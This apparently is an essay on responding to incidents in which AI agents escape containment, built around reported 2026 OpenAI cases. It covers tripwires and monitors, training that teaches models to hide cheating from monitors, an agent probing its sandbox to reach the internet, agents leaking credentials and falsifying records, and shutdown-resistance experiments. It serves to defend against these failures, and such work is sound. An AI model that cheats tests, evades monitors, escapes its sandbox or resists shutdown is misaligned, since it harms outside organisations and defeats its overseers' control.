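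OpenAI also tested a tool it offers to customers, in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission before the agent can carry it out. In preliminary experiments, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Unlike an alarm, it can block an action before any harm occurs. But this test was also retrospective, and OpenAI gives no false alarm rate.

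A more convincing trial would test the monitor on a normal day's runs mixed with records of several incidents its designers had never seen. Outsiders would choose the incidents, and the developer would publish the misses and false alarms.

### Thresholds that move

A company has the strongest reason to relax a threshold when a valuable model reaches it. In August 2026, as its models reached the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety rules were outdated and began to rewrite them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The version of Anthropic's policy in METR's comparison required safeguards at each capability threshold, but the commitments to delay in its current policy depend partly on what competitors are doing.

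A developer may have good reasons to change its rules. The early thresholds were educated guesses, as Karnofsky says, and he expects developers to revise them as they learn more. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, so reaching the threshold did have consequences. But outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from an excuse when the company makes the change under commercial pressure.

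Developers can decide in advance how thresholds may be changed. A looser threshold could apply only to the next model, never to one that has already reached the old threshold or is close to it. Someone not responsible for the release would have to approve the change, and the company would publish the old and new wording with its reasons. A stricter threshold could take effect immediately.

### Staff who stop believing the alarm

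People who investigate 1,000 false alarms a day will soon assume the next one is false too. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and June, before the July attack, and work continued. The company's public account doesn't show whether staff had come to assume that alarms were false. OpenAI paused frontier training after a model escaped on 20 September, so a company's response to such signals can change.

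The second check helps, because staff have good reason to take an alarm seriously when nearly half are real. The developer can also insert realistic test alarms and record how many the staff catch and how quickly. Anyone who dismisses an alarm should write down why, so that a colleague can review a sample of the reasons each week. If one tripwire causes most of the false alarms, the developer should repair or replace it. Telling staff to be more vigilant is unlikely to work for long.

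### Training on the alarm

When a monitor catches a model cheating, the obvious response is to penalise the model for it in training. This may teach the model to avoid the alarm instead of the cheating. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing a coding test and loses 1 point if a monitor of its reasoning raises an alarm:

| What the agent does | Chance of passing | Chance of an alarm | Average score |
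|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task honestly | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |

The penalty makes silent cheating the best choice and open cheating the worst, so the developer sees fewer alarms and might conclude that the problem has gone away.

Baker and colleagues gave a less advanced model coding tasks in which it could alter the tests but was instructed not to. They counted the model as cheating if its work no longer passed once they undid any changes to the tests. Under ordinary training, the rate of cheating rose steadily, and the model wrote about it so openly in its reasoning that a monitor reading that reasoning eventually caught nearly all of it. The researchers then made the monitor's output part of the reward. At first, the model became more capable without cheating more. With further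 training, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to cheat.

This danger is easy to miss because behavior improves at first. A model may not have discovered silent cheating yet, so the penalty initially pushes it toward honest work. A developer who checks the results then will think the method is safe. Baker and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell when the reasoning has become misleading. They suggest that developers may have to accept somewhat weaker or more expensive models to keep the reasoning informative.

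A developer can use an alarm without making it part of the reward. This answers the strongest objection to ignoring the alarm in training, which is that the bad behaviour stays in place. In the same study, staff used the alarms to find the faults that made the two widespread cheats possible. After they repaired the faults, the rate of each cheat fell quickly. A developer can also return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began. Even repairs may have a slight side effect, because they remove only the opportunities for cheating that the monitor can detect. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility but have found no evidence of it.

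OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that a model's written reasoning is informative partly because training does not punish the model for what it writes there. But Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agrees. Because such mistakes can happen by accident, a written policy is not enough, and the training software itself should withhold the reasoning from graders.

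Following the July attack, OpenAI intends to use reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour throughout the reinforcement learning of its most capable models. Its incident report doesn't specify what those reward models will evaluate. If they judge only actions, the written reasoning can still serve as an independent check, but alarms on those actions would become less reliable because the model would have learned to avoid triggering them. A developer should therefore reserve some alarms that never influence training. These should include decoys, since a model penalised for touching decoys might learn to recognise them.

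Researchers can also test whether an alarm still works. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes several ways to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. One is to change something about the task and check whether the monitor can detect the effect. In April 2026 the team released most of its test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other developers can run the same tests. A sensible developer would repeat them regularly during training and treat a large drop in monitorability as a tripwire. The tests cover known situations and can't guarantee that a monitor will catch a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI, which developed the tests, expects that reasoning may become harder to monitor, and uses this monitoring as one of several safeguards.

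### Behaviour that differs under test

A model that behaves differently during testing may appear less capable than it is, or stay within limits it would otherwise cross. The experts consulted by the Institute for Security and Technology warn that testing a model once before release won't be enough for the next generation of systems, and recommend continuous monitoring during use.

The same tripwires should therefore operate during training, tests and ordinary work, and an alarm should count equally in all of them. A test that raises no alarm is weaker evidence than one that does. Infrastructure signals help because they record what a run did to real machines, regardless of what situation the model believed it was in. Staff can also compare how often alarms occur in each setting. If agents try to cross a limit five times as often per thousand hours in ordinary internal work as in tests, the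 tests do not represent how the model behaves. The developer should then stop using those tests to justify wider access until someone has explained the difference.

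## The first hours: stopping the system and limiting harm to others

A tripwire limits harm only if the system stops soon after the alarm. The people on call may have little more than an alert and a run number. They can still take the first steps without knowing what the agent was trying to do, if the plan already lists those steps in order.

### Six actions in order

The order below starts with harm to outsiders, because the developer can't undo it, and leaves slower work until the system has stopped.

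1. Cut the run's connections to anything outside the company, using equipment that the agent can't change. This is quick, and staff can reverse it if the alarm turns out to be false.
2. Halt the run. Staff should freeze it and leave the machine on, because switching the machine off erases its memory.
3. Halt every other run that uses the same model or can read the same storage.
4. Revoke every credential that the agents held or could have read, along with any keys that can issue new ones.
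5. Copy the evidence before anyone repairs or rebuilds anything.
6. Check from outside the affected systems that nothing is still running.

The network cut comes before the halt because a halt may be incomplete. OpenAI's Control Room can stop a model from producing output, but the research program around the model may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If an agent has written a script that sends requests to another company, the script could keep running after the model stops, but it can't reach anyone without a network connection.

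The July attack shows why related runs have to stop too. Axios reports that the leftover material a second research model reused on 19 July included a signing key, which the model used to create a new administrator credential. Halting the earlier agents would not have prevented this, so staff have to replace the keys that issue credentials as well as the credentials themselves.

Responders normally halt agents before revoking their credentials, because an agent that loses one login while running may look for another. Credentials for other people's systems are an exception. The agent may have copied them to a place the developer doesn't control, so somebody should ask those systems' owners to cancel them immediately.

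For the last step, staff need evidence that the agent could not have altered. They can compare the list of halted runs with network traffic, the machines' power use and the computing provider's bill. If a supposedly idle machine is drawing full power, something is still running on it. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider.

The order of these steps matters most when one engineer is alone at night, since three people on call can do several at once. The order may also need to change for agents that work on customers' systems, because cutting the connection halfway through a database repair could leave the database unusable. The plan for such an agent should include a way to undo unfinished changes.

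### How much to stop

The narrowest stop affects one user's session. For a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole session for signs that the model is getting round a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. Leaving that decision to the user is reasonable when a mistake would mainly affect them, but it's a poor arrangement when the agent may have entered somebody else's system, because the user may just want the task finished.

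In training and evaluation, the right scope depends on what other runs share with the one that raised the alarm:

| What staff have found | What to stop |
|---|---|
| The instructions or test for a task are faulty | Every run of that type of task, on any model |
| The containment has a gap | Every run in that environment whose model might be able to use the gap |
| The model behaves the same way on unrelated tasks | The whole model family, including other checkpoints and derived models |
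| An agent may have altered the tools that monitor or stop runs | Everything that depends on those tools |
| Nobody knows the cause yet | Every run that could do the same kind of harm |

The last row will usually apply during the first hour. Suppose 40 runs share an environment with an unknown gap, and each has a 1% chance per day of finding it. The chance that at least one finds it within a day is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Stopping only the run that triggered the alarm lowers this to about 32%.

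It is safer to start with a wide stop and narrow it as the investigation rules out causes. In July, OpenAI instead widened its stop over ten days as it learned more. This kept more research going, but it also left other copies of the model in use while staff were still working out what the model had done.

A broad shutdown interrupts research, and it also leaves staff less able to see what happened if it includes the AI models they use for monitoring and investigation. Many monitors are themselves AI models, and investigators may need a model to read millions of lines of logs. The developer should run its monitors separately and decide before an incident which ones will stay on.

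Staff can also decide which runs to pause based on what the runs are permitted to do, as OpenAI did after the July attack when it paused research runs that could execute code or use certain tools. A model that can only write text to a file has far fewer ways to harm outsiders, so some runs with such a model can continue. The order to pause should name the models, activities and environments it covers, plus any exceptions, because just "pause training" leaves it unclear whether an evaluation should stop.

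### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI's next publicly reported escape tested its new rules. Most of what follows comes from the company's incident report, quoted at length in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had spent weeks improving its sandboxes and monitors, but on 20 September the shutdown failed even though the monitor worked.

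An agent in a training run had to identify a person who had published a blog post, using biographical details and clues from the post. It could search a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have live internet access. Its search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent tried other search engines but couldn't reach them. It then guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, so it downloaded the benchmark's data from the stored web and looked for the answer there.

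When that didn't work either, the agent began testing its network access. It reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering. It asked a test question about the capital of France, got an answer, and then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and the other four asked for ways to search the web, fetch websites or open a broader connection. The agent never identified the person, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

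The goal of finishing the task explains all of these actions, including the attempt to get wider access, so the record gives no particular reason to suspect another aim. But OpenAI's staff could see that a run without internet permission was online without first settling what the system's aim was.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Business Standard reports that this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

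The whole episode therefore lasted up to about 168 minutes: 15 before the alert, 3 before the acknowledgement and 150 before the stop. About 153 of those minutes, or 91%, came after the alert. If the monitor was faster than 15 minutes, the share was even higher. Time is only a rough measure of exposure, since an agent can do most of its damage in one minute, but it does show where OpenAI had the most to gain:

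| Change to the response | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 168 minutes | |
| The monitor takes half as long to raise the alert | About 160 minutes | 4% |
| Staff stop the run 30 minutes after the alert | 45 minutes | 73% |
| The run stops automatically one minute after the alert | 16 minutes | 90% |

OpenAI already had a 30-minute limit for stopping a run when staff could not dismiss an alert, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. On 20 September, the run continued for about two hours past that limit.

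Staff who expect a dangerous run to stop automatically may assume that a run still going has been checked and found harmless. It is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way, but a plan should prevent this mistake. If the system has not confirmed a stop within, say, two minutes, the person on call should stop the run by hand. They can find out later why the automatic stop failed.

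OpenAI had approved the run on the basis of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But as OpenAI summarises it, the case included no assumption about how soon a run would stop after detection, and detection does not protect anyone until the run stops. A better safety case would set a maximum time between the first forbidden connection and the last, and cite drills that met that limit.

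After stopping the affected run, OpenAI widened the pause to all training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to its report, the pause also covered inference (running a trained model), but only "with tool-use (defined broadly)". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes Micah Carroll, an OpenAI manager, saying that "all inference" for those models remained stopped. The two descriptions may have been equivalent in practice, but a researcher using a model without tools would have needed to know which one applied.

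The wide scope made sense because the gap was in network controls that other runs might share. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, which seems fair, since the run is known only to have questioned a chatbot. But Kahn notes that it was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its improvements in August. He also reports that Transluce, an independent research organisation, claims an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered his questions about the claim, so the known incident may not be the only one.

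### Testing the entire chain

The live drill described earlier starts when a staff member orders a stop. A drill like that on 19 September could have succeeded and still missed the next day's failure, which happened between the alert and the order. In a better test, a harmless program sets off a tripwire in a real training environment, and staff measure the time from that alarm to the last model output and the last network connection.

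In some drills, the testers should secretly disable the automatic stop to see whether anyone steps in. Suppose the automatic stop takes one minute and works 95% of the time, and a failure leaves the run going for 150 minutes. The average time to stop is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 150, or about 8.5 minutes. Making the automatic stop 99% reliable would reduce the average to 2.5 minutes. Keeping it at 95% but training staff to take over within 10 minutes would reduce the average to about 1.5 minutes, probably at much lower cost.

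A few successful drills are only weak evidence that a shutdown will work reliably. A shutdown that fails 14% of the time would still pass 20 drills in a row about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate of 5% with similar confidence, the developer needs about 60 successes in a row. That is too many for staff to organise by hand, so most of these tests should run automatically, with people taking part in some.

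OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In November OpenAI added Control Room, which can withdraw a single research job's permission to use a model. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put this check in the central software that runs the models because the programs for individual research jobs change too often to contain a critical safeguard.

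Control Room can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is working to remove the delay. An agent that takes a step every five seconds could take seven more steps in that time, and 1,200 such agents could take 8,400. For most incidents, this would still be much better than two and a half hours.

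However, the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor triggers the stop. The Insider reports that monitors can do this on their own, and setting them up that way would remove the human delay seen in September. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results. OpenAI also has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

### Finding the people affected

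Once the runs have stopped, the developer's most urgent work is to limit harm to people outside the company. They may have an intruder's account on their system or a stolen password in circulation without knowing it. The developer often has the best record of what the agents did, so it should contact victims before they get in touch.

Investigators can start with the list of outside addresses the agents contacted. They can then look for signs that an agent logged in, changed something or read private data, and first warn the organisations where they find such signs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes such a search, which identified other organisations whose publicly exposed credentials the agents had used in the attack.

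Tracing unauthorised activity and notifying the organisations affected can take months. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was searching petabytes of logs (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). He admitted the company had been slower than it would have liked because it was trying to balance openness with a clear understanding of events.

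That balance is reasonable for a public account, but it is a weaker reason to delay a private warning, because the recipient can check its own records and may understand the event before the developer does. A first message needs to give only the system involved, the times, the addresses the agents used, what they seem to have done, and a person to contact. It can say that the facts may change. Because such a message looks a lot like attempted fraud, the developer should send it to the organisation's published security contact and offer a way to verify it.

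Usually only the owner of a credential, or the service that issued it, can cancel it. The developer should tell them which credential the agents used without repeating it in full, and must not log in to test whether it still works. The developer should also ask the owner to look for accounts the agents may have created, because changing a password does not remove them.

Material that agents have left in public also needs quick attention, because other agents can find it. OpenAI reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. TechSpot reports that one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's GitHub credential while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. The owner should cancel an exposed credential before anyone removes the page, since somebody may already have copied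 the credential. Staff should save the page as evidence and then ask the site to take it down.

If the agents used a flaw in a supplier's product, the developer should warn the supplier, because every other customer may have the same flaw. The developer should normally do this privately and give the supplier time to repair the product before publishing anything. In later security tests, for example, OpenAI's agents found a weakness in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software. Brotli's programmers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They did so after OpenAI warned them, The Straits Times reports.

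### Two cases of late notice

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechSpot, OpenAI did not tell the authorities until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

Even if no patient's privacy suffered, the delay kept the portal's owner from investigating while the evidence was fresh. If the portal keeps detailed logs for 90 days, for example, the record of an agent entering on 15 June would disappear on 13 September. A government warned after that date would have to rely on OpenAI's account. Any opening the agent had used would also have stayed available to others all summer.

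A delay like this can build up before the developer discovers the access, or between the discovery and the warning. Better searches of old logs shorten the first part. The second depends on policy, and the plan can set a one-day limit for warning any organisation whose system an agent has entered. The legal deadlines described earlier allow much longer, and many incidents fall outside them.

OpenAI's agents also made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, dating back to mid-May. Outside researchers documented the edits, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about them for weeks without disclosing them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. At half a minute per edit, checking them would take the forum's volunteers about 125 hours. OpenAI could reduce this work by giving them a complete list of the edits from its logs.

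OpenAI explained that it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, so it followed a standard playbook, contacted the victim at once and published an account the next day. It regarded the forum edits as misalignment similar to examples it had already described. The company had traditionally handled misalignment as a research question and reported it in papers and other research publications. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to change this practice, said that the field had no clear standard for reporting such events, and promised a framework.

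The forum's owner doesn't care which department at OpenAI handles the event, so the rule for private notice should depend on what the agent accessed or changed. If it changed an outsider's system, used their credentials or read their private data, the developer should warn them, whether the cause was a faulty task, a habit or a conflicting aim. The developer can decide separately what the public needs to know.

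### When the developer can't stop the system alone

In all of these cases, OpenAI could still stop its own runs. It might lose that ability if an agent took over the tools that control the machines or copied a model's weights to computers elsewhere. OpenAI would then need help from organisations that control something the agent does not.

The first of these is the company that supplies the computers. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. An agent with such control might interfere with the developer's commands, but a computing provider can often still suspend the customer's account or switch off the machines. A frontier model also needs a lot of specialised hardware, which limits where a stolen copy could run at full speed. But the provider may not know what a customer's program is computing, so it needs account names, machine numbers or other clues from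 the developer.

Network operators and website owners can block the agent's traffic. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew they were there. When agents send their traffic through services that other people use, as those agents did, blocking it may also cut off ordinary customers.

Tech Policy Press' *The real lesson of OpenAI's rogue agent isn't alignment* argues that no single company can secure AI agents, because different organisations run the networks that make up the internet. This is true of an agent that has left its developer's machines. The developer is still responsible for strong containment, since only the developer can act before the agent gets out.

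To prepare for this kind of cooperation, the developer and its provider need to name contacts, agree on what the provider will switch off, and set up a way to confirm that a request is genuine. Without that check, an agent or a criminal could impersonate the developer and shut down a healthy service, or impersonate the provider and cancel a real request. The developer and provider should rehearse the procedure over a channel that doesn't rely on the affected network.

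Governments can compel a company that won't act. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and The Next Web (2026) reports that the Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. It is less clear how far the law covers a model that never reached the market, as with the EU's reporting duties. In the United States, Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions about the attack and had received only a partial answer by early September.

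A government order to the developer is useful when the company can stop its system but will not. If the company cannot stop it, the government has to turn to computing providers and network operators, some of them in other countries. It then needs technical staff who can judge the developer's evidence within hours, and powers already defined in law.

### Whether drastic measures are proportionate

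Some people argue that if an AI system escapes its developer's control, shutting down data centres, parts of the internet or even the power supply would be a proportionate response. They reason that a powerful system could do enormous damage, and that a shutdown would do less harm than a catastrophe.

But the harm from the shutdown is certain, while the threat may not be real and the shutdown may not end it. Let *C* be the harm a measure causes, *B* the harm it would avert if the threat is real, and *p* the probability that the threat is real. The measure is worth taking only if *pB* is greater than *C*, so *p* has to exceed *C*/*B*. Unlike the earlier calculation for pausing a research run, this one counts all of *C* even when the threat is real, because hospitals and businesses lose their services either way.

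Suppose an escaped model may be running somewhere in one group of commercial data centres, and would do $20 billion of damage if it is. The responders consider three measures, each in addition to the ones above it:

| Measure | Cost | Reduction in the chance of damage if the threat is real | Harm averted | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the suspicious accounts | $5 million | 20 percentage points | $4 billion | 0.125% |
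| Shut down the data centres for a day | $1 billion | A further 10 points | $2 billion | 50% |
| Cut off the country's internet for a day | $10 billion | A further 5 points | $1 billion | Never worthwhile |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate a general point. Slight evidence is enough to justify the narrow measure, and once it is in place, a drastic measure can prevent less additional harm. Comparing the drastic measure with doing nothing therefore overstates its benefit.

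The strongest reply is that the damage could be far greater. If the model threatened $20 trillion of damage, a thousand times more, closing the data centres would be worthwhile at a probability of only 0.05%, and cutting off the internet would be worthwhile at 1%. The decision would then depend almost entirely on whether the measure would work, and the five percentage points credited to the internet shutdown are a guess.

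Shutting down power or the internet may not stop the system. A model that has copied itself to several countries may survive a shutdown in one, and a copy on a disk can start again when the power returns. An internet shutdown would also cut off the people trying to find the copies, warn potential victims and distribute repairs. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the policy institute RAND examined last-resort options, including a global internet shutdown, high-altitude nuclear explosions to disable electronics, and specialised AI programs to fight the rogue system. He found serious problems with all of them and warned that existing tools might not be effective.

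None of the publicly known incidents of 2026 came close to justifying such drastic measures. Where responders knew about the activity and acted, they stopped it by halting runs, blocking access or revoking credentials. Drastic measures could be proportionate only against a system that threatens far greater harm, after narrower steps have failed, and with some evidence that the shutdown would reach the copies that matter. A government that wants to keep the option should work out in advance which hospitals, emergency services and communications must stay on, and how to restore the rest without restarting the AI system.

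## Preserving the system and finding out what it was pursuing

Once the runs have stopped and the affected organisations have been warned, the developer should keep one exact copy of the model unaltered and use other copies for experiments and repairs. Staff may want to delete the model or immediately start training the behaviour out of it. Without a preserved copy, either step would damage the best evidence of why the model acted as it did.

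Besides the weights, investigators need the instructions, the tools, the software that connected them to the model, and the task with its grader to repeat a run. To repeat a stretch of training, they also need the training data and the optimiser state, a set of running averages that the training procedure carries from one step to the next.

Staff can easily destroy some of this evidence while making repairs. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI replaced its package service with a new one that started empty. METR reports that this erased the agents' earlier message board. OpenAI had saved the old service's storage the day before, which probably helped it establish later that agents had been leaving files there since April.

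### What each choice destroys

| Choice | Evidence of the cause | Useful abilities | Chance to test a repair | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every copy | Only the records survive | Lost | Lost | None from these weights, if staff found every copy |
| Quarantine | Kept | Kept, but out of use | Kept | Theft |
| Roll back | Kept only if staff also save the newer version | Loses whatever the model learned since the earlier checkpoint | Kept only if staff also save the newer version | The earlier version may already have the problem |
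| Retrain at once | Altered, or lost if staff overwrite the original | Mostly kept | Poor without the original for comparison | The cause may survive out of sight |

Quarantine is the only choice that leaves the other three open. The developer can also combine choices, for instance by quarantining the newer version and giving customers an earlier one.

A rollback works only if the earlier checkpoint is free of the problem, which may be hard to establish. In the experiment on OpenAI's o3 described at the beginning, the late checkpoint broke its promise 78 percentage points more often when the grader supposedly rewarded completion. The gap was already 16 points for the earlier checkpoint, so a developer who rolled back to it would still have had a model with a milder form of the same habit.

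### Why retraining should wait

Suppose a model breaks into a neighbouring system in 30 of 100 test runs. Staff retrain it on similar tasks, penalise every break-in and repeat the test, and now it breaks in 0 times out of 100. The model may have lost the habit, or it may have learned to recognise this kind of test. To tell which, investigators need settings that the retraining did not cover:

| Setting | Original model | Retrained model, if the habit has gone | Retrained model, if it recognises the test |
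|---|---|---|---|
| The test used in retraining | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| The same task with different software | 28% | 0% | 15% |
| A different task with the same opportunity | 25% | 0% | 20% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why staff need to keep the original model. If they have overwritten it and the retrained model behaves well on the new tasks, they can't tell whether the retraining worked or whether the original would have behaved well on those tasks too.

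Retraining can also change what the model writes in its reasoning. A model may keep misbehaving after it stops writing about it, as the experiments on penalising alarms showed. Investigators would then lose both the symptom and the clearest record of its cause. If customers urgently need a repaired model, the developer can retrain a copy while the investigation continues on the original.

### Guarding the weights

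Storing a quarantined model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes two terabytes and costs roughly $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices. The main drawback of quarantine is the risk that someone steals the model. A thief could run it without any of the developer's safeguards, and the developer could never get it back.

How much deletion reduces this risk depends on what else a thief could steal. If the developer runs a similar model on thousands of machines, a thief would probably target that model instead, and deleting the quarantined copy would do little to reduce the risk. Let *q* be the amount by which keeping the copy raises the chance of a theft each year, *L* the harm that the theft would cause, and *V* the value of what investigators expect to learn from the copy in that year. The developer should keep the copy while *V* is greater than *qL*.

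Suppose *q* is 0.1% and *L* is $1 billion, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. If the investigation has a 2% chance of preventing another billion-dollar incident, *V* is $20 million, and the developer should keep the weights. Once the investigation ends, *V* may fall close to zero while the risk of theft continues, so the decision to keep the weights needs a review date. For a model that could help somebody kill millions of people, *L* is so large that a developer with weak security might be right to delete the weights immediately and keep only the records.

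Encryption makes it easier to choose between keeping and deleting the weights. The developer can put the encrypted weights on storage that no agent or research service can reach, and divide the key between two people. The key shouldn't be kept with the company's other secrets, since OpenAI's agents read 956 such secrets in July. If the developer later decides to delete the weights, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless, including backups that staff have forgotten.

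Some people would also keep the weights because the system might have interests of its own. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the promise but notes that it ends if the company does. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) lists possible risks to the models' welfare among several downsides of retiring them. The company is unsure whether its models have any moral status and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, does not promise to act on their preferences in every case. Sceptics think the models have no interests to protect. One of them, quoted in a comment on one of Mowshowitz's posts, calls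 current models "a stateless bag of floating point numbers". A developer can quarantine a model without settling whether it has interests, because its value as evidence is enough reason to keep it. The question is harder to avoid once the model has no further use as evidence and the only other consideration is the risk of theft.

### The investigation, step by step

The investigators' job is to find out whether a faulty task, a learned habit or a conflicting aim lay behind the act. METR wants such investigations to ask, according to The Decoder, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned repair would remove the cause. A sensible order of work is:

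1. Reproduce the act. Investigators run a copy of the model with the same instructions and tools, under stricter containment, and with dummy versions of every system it attacked. They repeat this many times, because models choose their steps partly at random. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs, there is still a 13% chance that 100 runs show nothing.
2. Change one feature of the setting at a time, such as the wording of an instruction, and measure how often the act occurs.
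3. Read the reasoning records, including those of runs in which nothing went wrong. Investigators should select the records by a simple rule, such as every run that used a certain service.
4. Compare checkpoints on one fixed set of tasks, find out when the behaviour appeared, and look at what training was rewarding at the time.
5. Examine the model's internal activity. If some pattern accompanies the act, investigators can suppress the pattern and see whether the act stops. Otherwise the pattern may only be a by-product.
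6. State which reading survives, how confident the investigators are, and what result would change their minds.

The third step is easy to get wrong. The first 285 or so transcripts that METR received came from a search for signs of intrusion, and they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later ran a simple search for every agent that had used the message board, which produced about 1,200 transcripts. The reviewers needed this fuller set to work out how the agents' large joint projects had developed and to discover that some agents had falsified parts of their records.

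The second step does most to separate the readings, provided that the investigators write down beforehand what each reading predicts:

| Change to the setting | A faulty task | A learned habit | A conflicting aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the task | The act stops | The act may continue wherever the shortcut still works | The act continues if it serves the aim |
| State which instruction takes priority | The act stops | The act becomes rarer, but may return in unfamiliar settings | The act may stop only where the model expects a check |
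| Remove the signs that this is a test | Little change | Little change | The act may become more common |

These are tendencies, and a single result can fit two columns. The results of several changes, taken together, can still rule out an interpretation that one result alone cannot.

### A dispute over shutdown

A disagreement in 2025 shows how much the second step can reveal. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, found that some models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Its *Help keep AI under human control* takes this as a sign that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are difficult to interrupt. Many people who heard of the result suspected that the models had a drive to survive.

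Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request maths problems one by one and submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem came a message that the next request would shut down its machine. If it complied, it could never submit its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made the next request immediately, a stricter measure than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as resistance. They ran each version 1,000 times:

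| What the researchers changed | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A warning in advance that a shutdown might come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| A clearer warning that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, but with the shutdown after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

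If the model had a strong drive to survive, the fourth version should have triggered it, but that version made no difference. The fifth removed the conflict between the two instructions, and the model stopped resisting. An unclear instruction had produced behaviour that looked like a goal of staying switched on. The model's reasoning supported this explanation. When it failed to comply after the first warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or save its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

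The experiment has weaknesses. The clearer warning also told the model to keep making requests, because the model had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. That version therefore changed two things at once. Also, 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million runs.

Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a survival drive. It agreed that they resisted largely to finish their task. But it had also tried telling models that the shutdown instruction took priority, and some of them still resisted. When the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own test, those prompts worked less well than the ones the researchers had written, so the exact wording matters a great deal. Palisade also doubts how much anyone can learn from removing a behaviour with a well-chosen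 prompt. It describes most current research of this kind as "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but give little evidence of when or why it would.

The two sides therefore agree on more than the headlines suggested, but they still dispute how worrying a drive to finish tasks is. In the discussion under the Google DeepMind post, one critic argued that avoiding shutdown for the sake of a task is the very reasoning to fear, since almost any task is easier for a system that stays on. A developer can forbid one such step in the prompt but can't list them all. Another participant answered that a goal from the prompt is much safer than one the model carries from task to task, because the developer can add limits to the prompt and the model will respect them.

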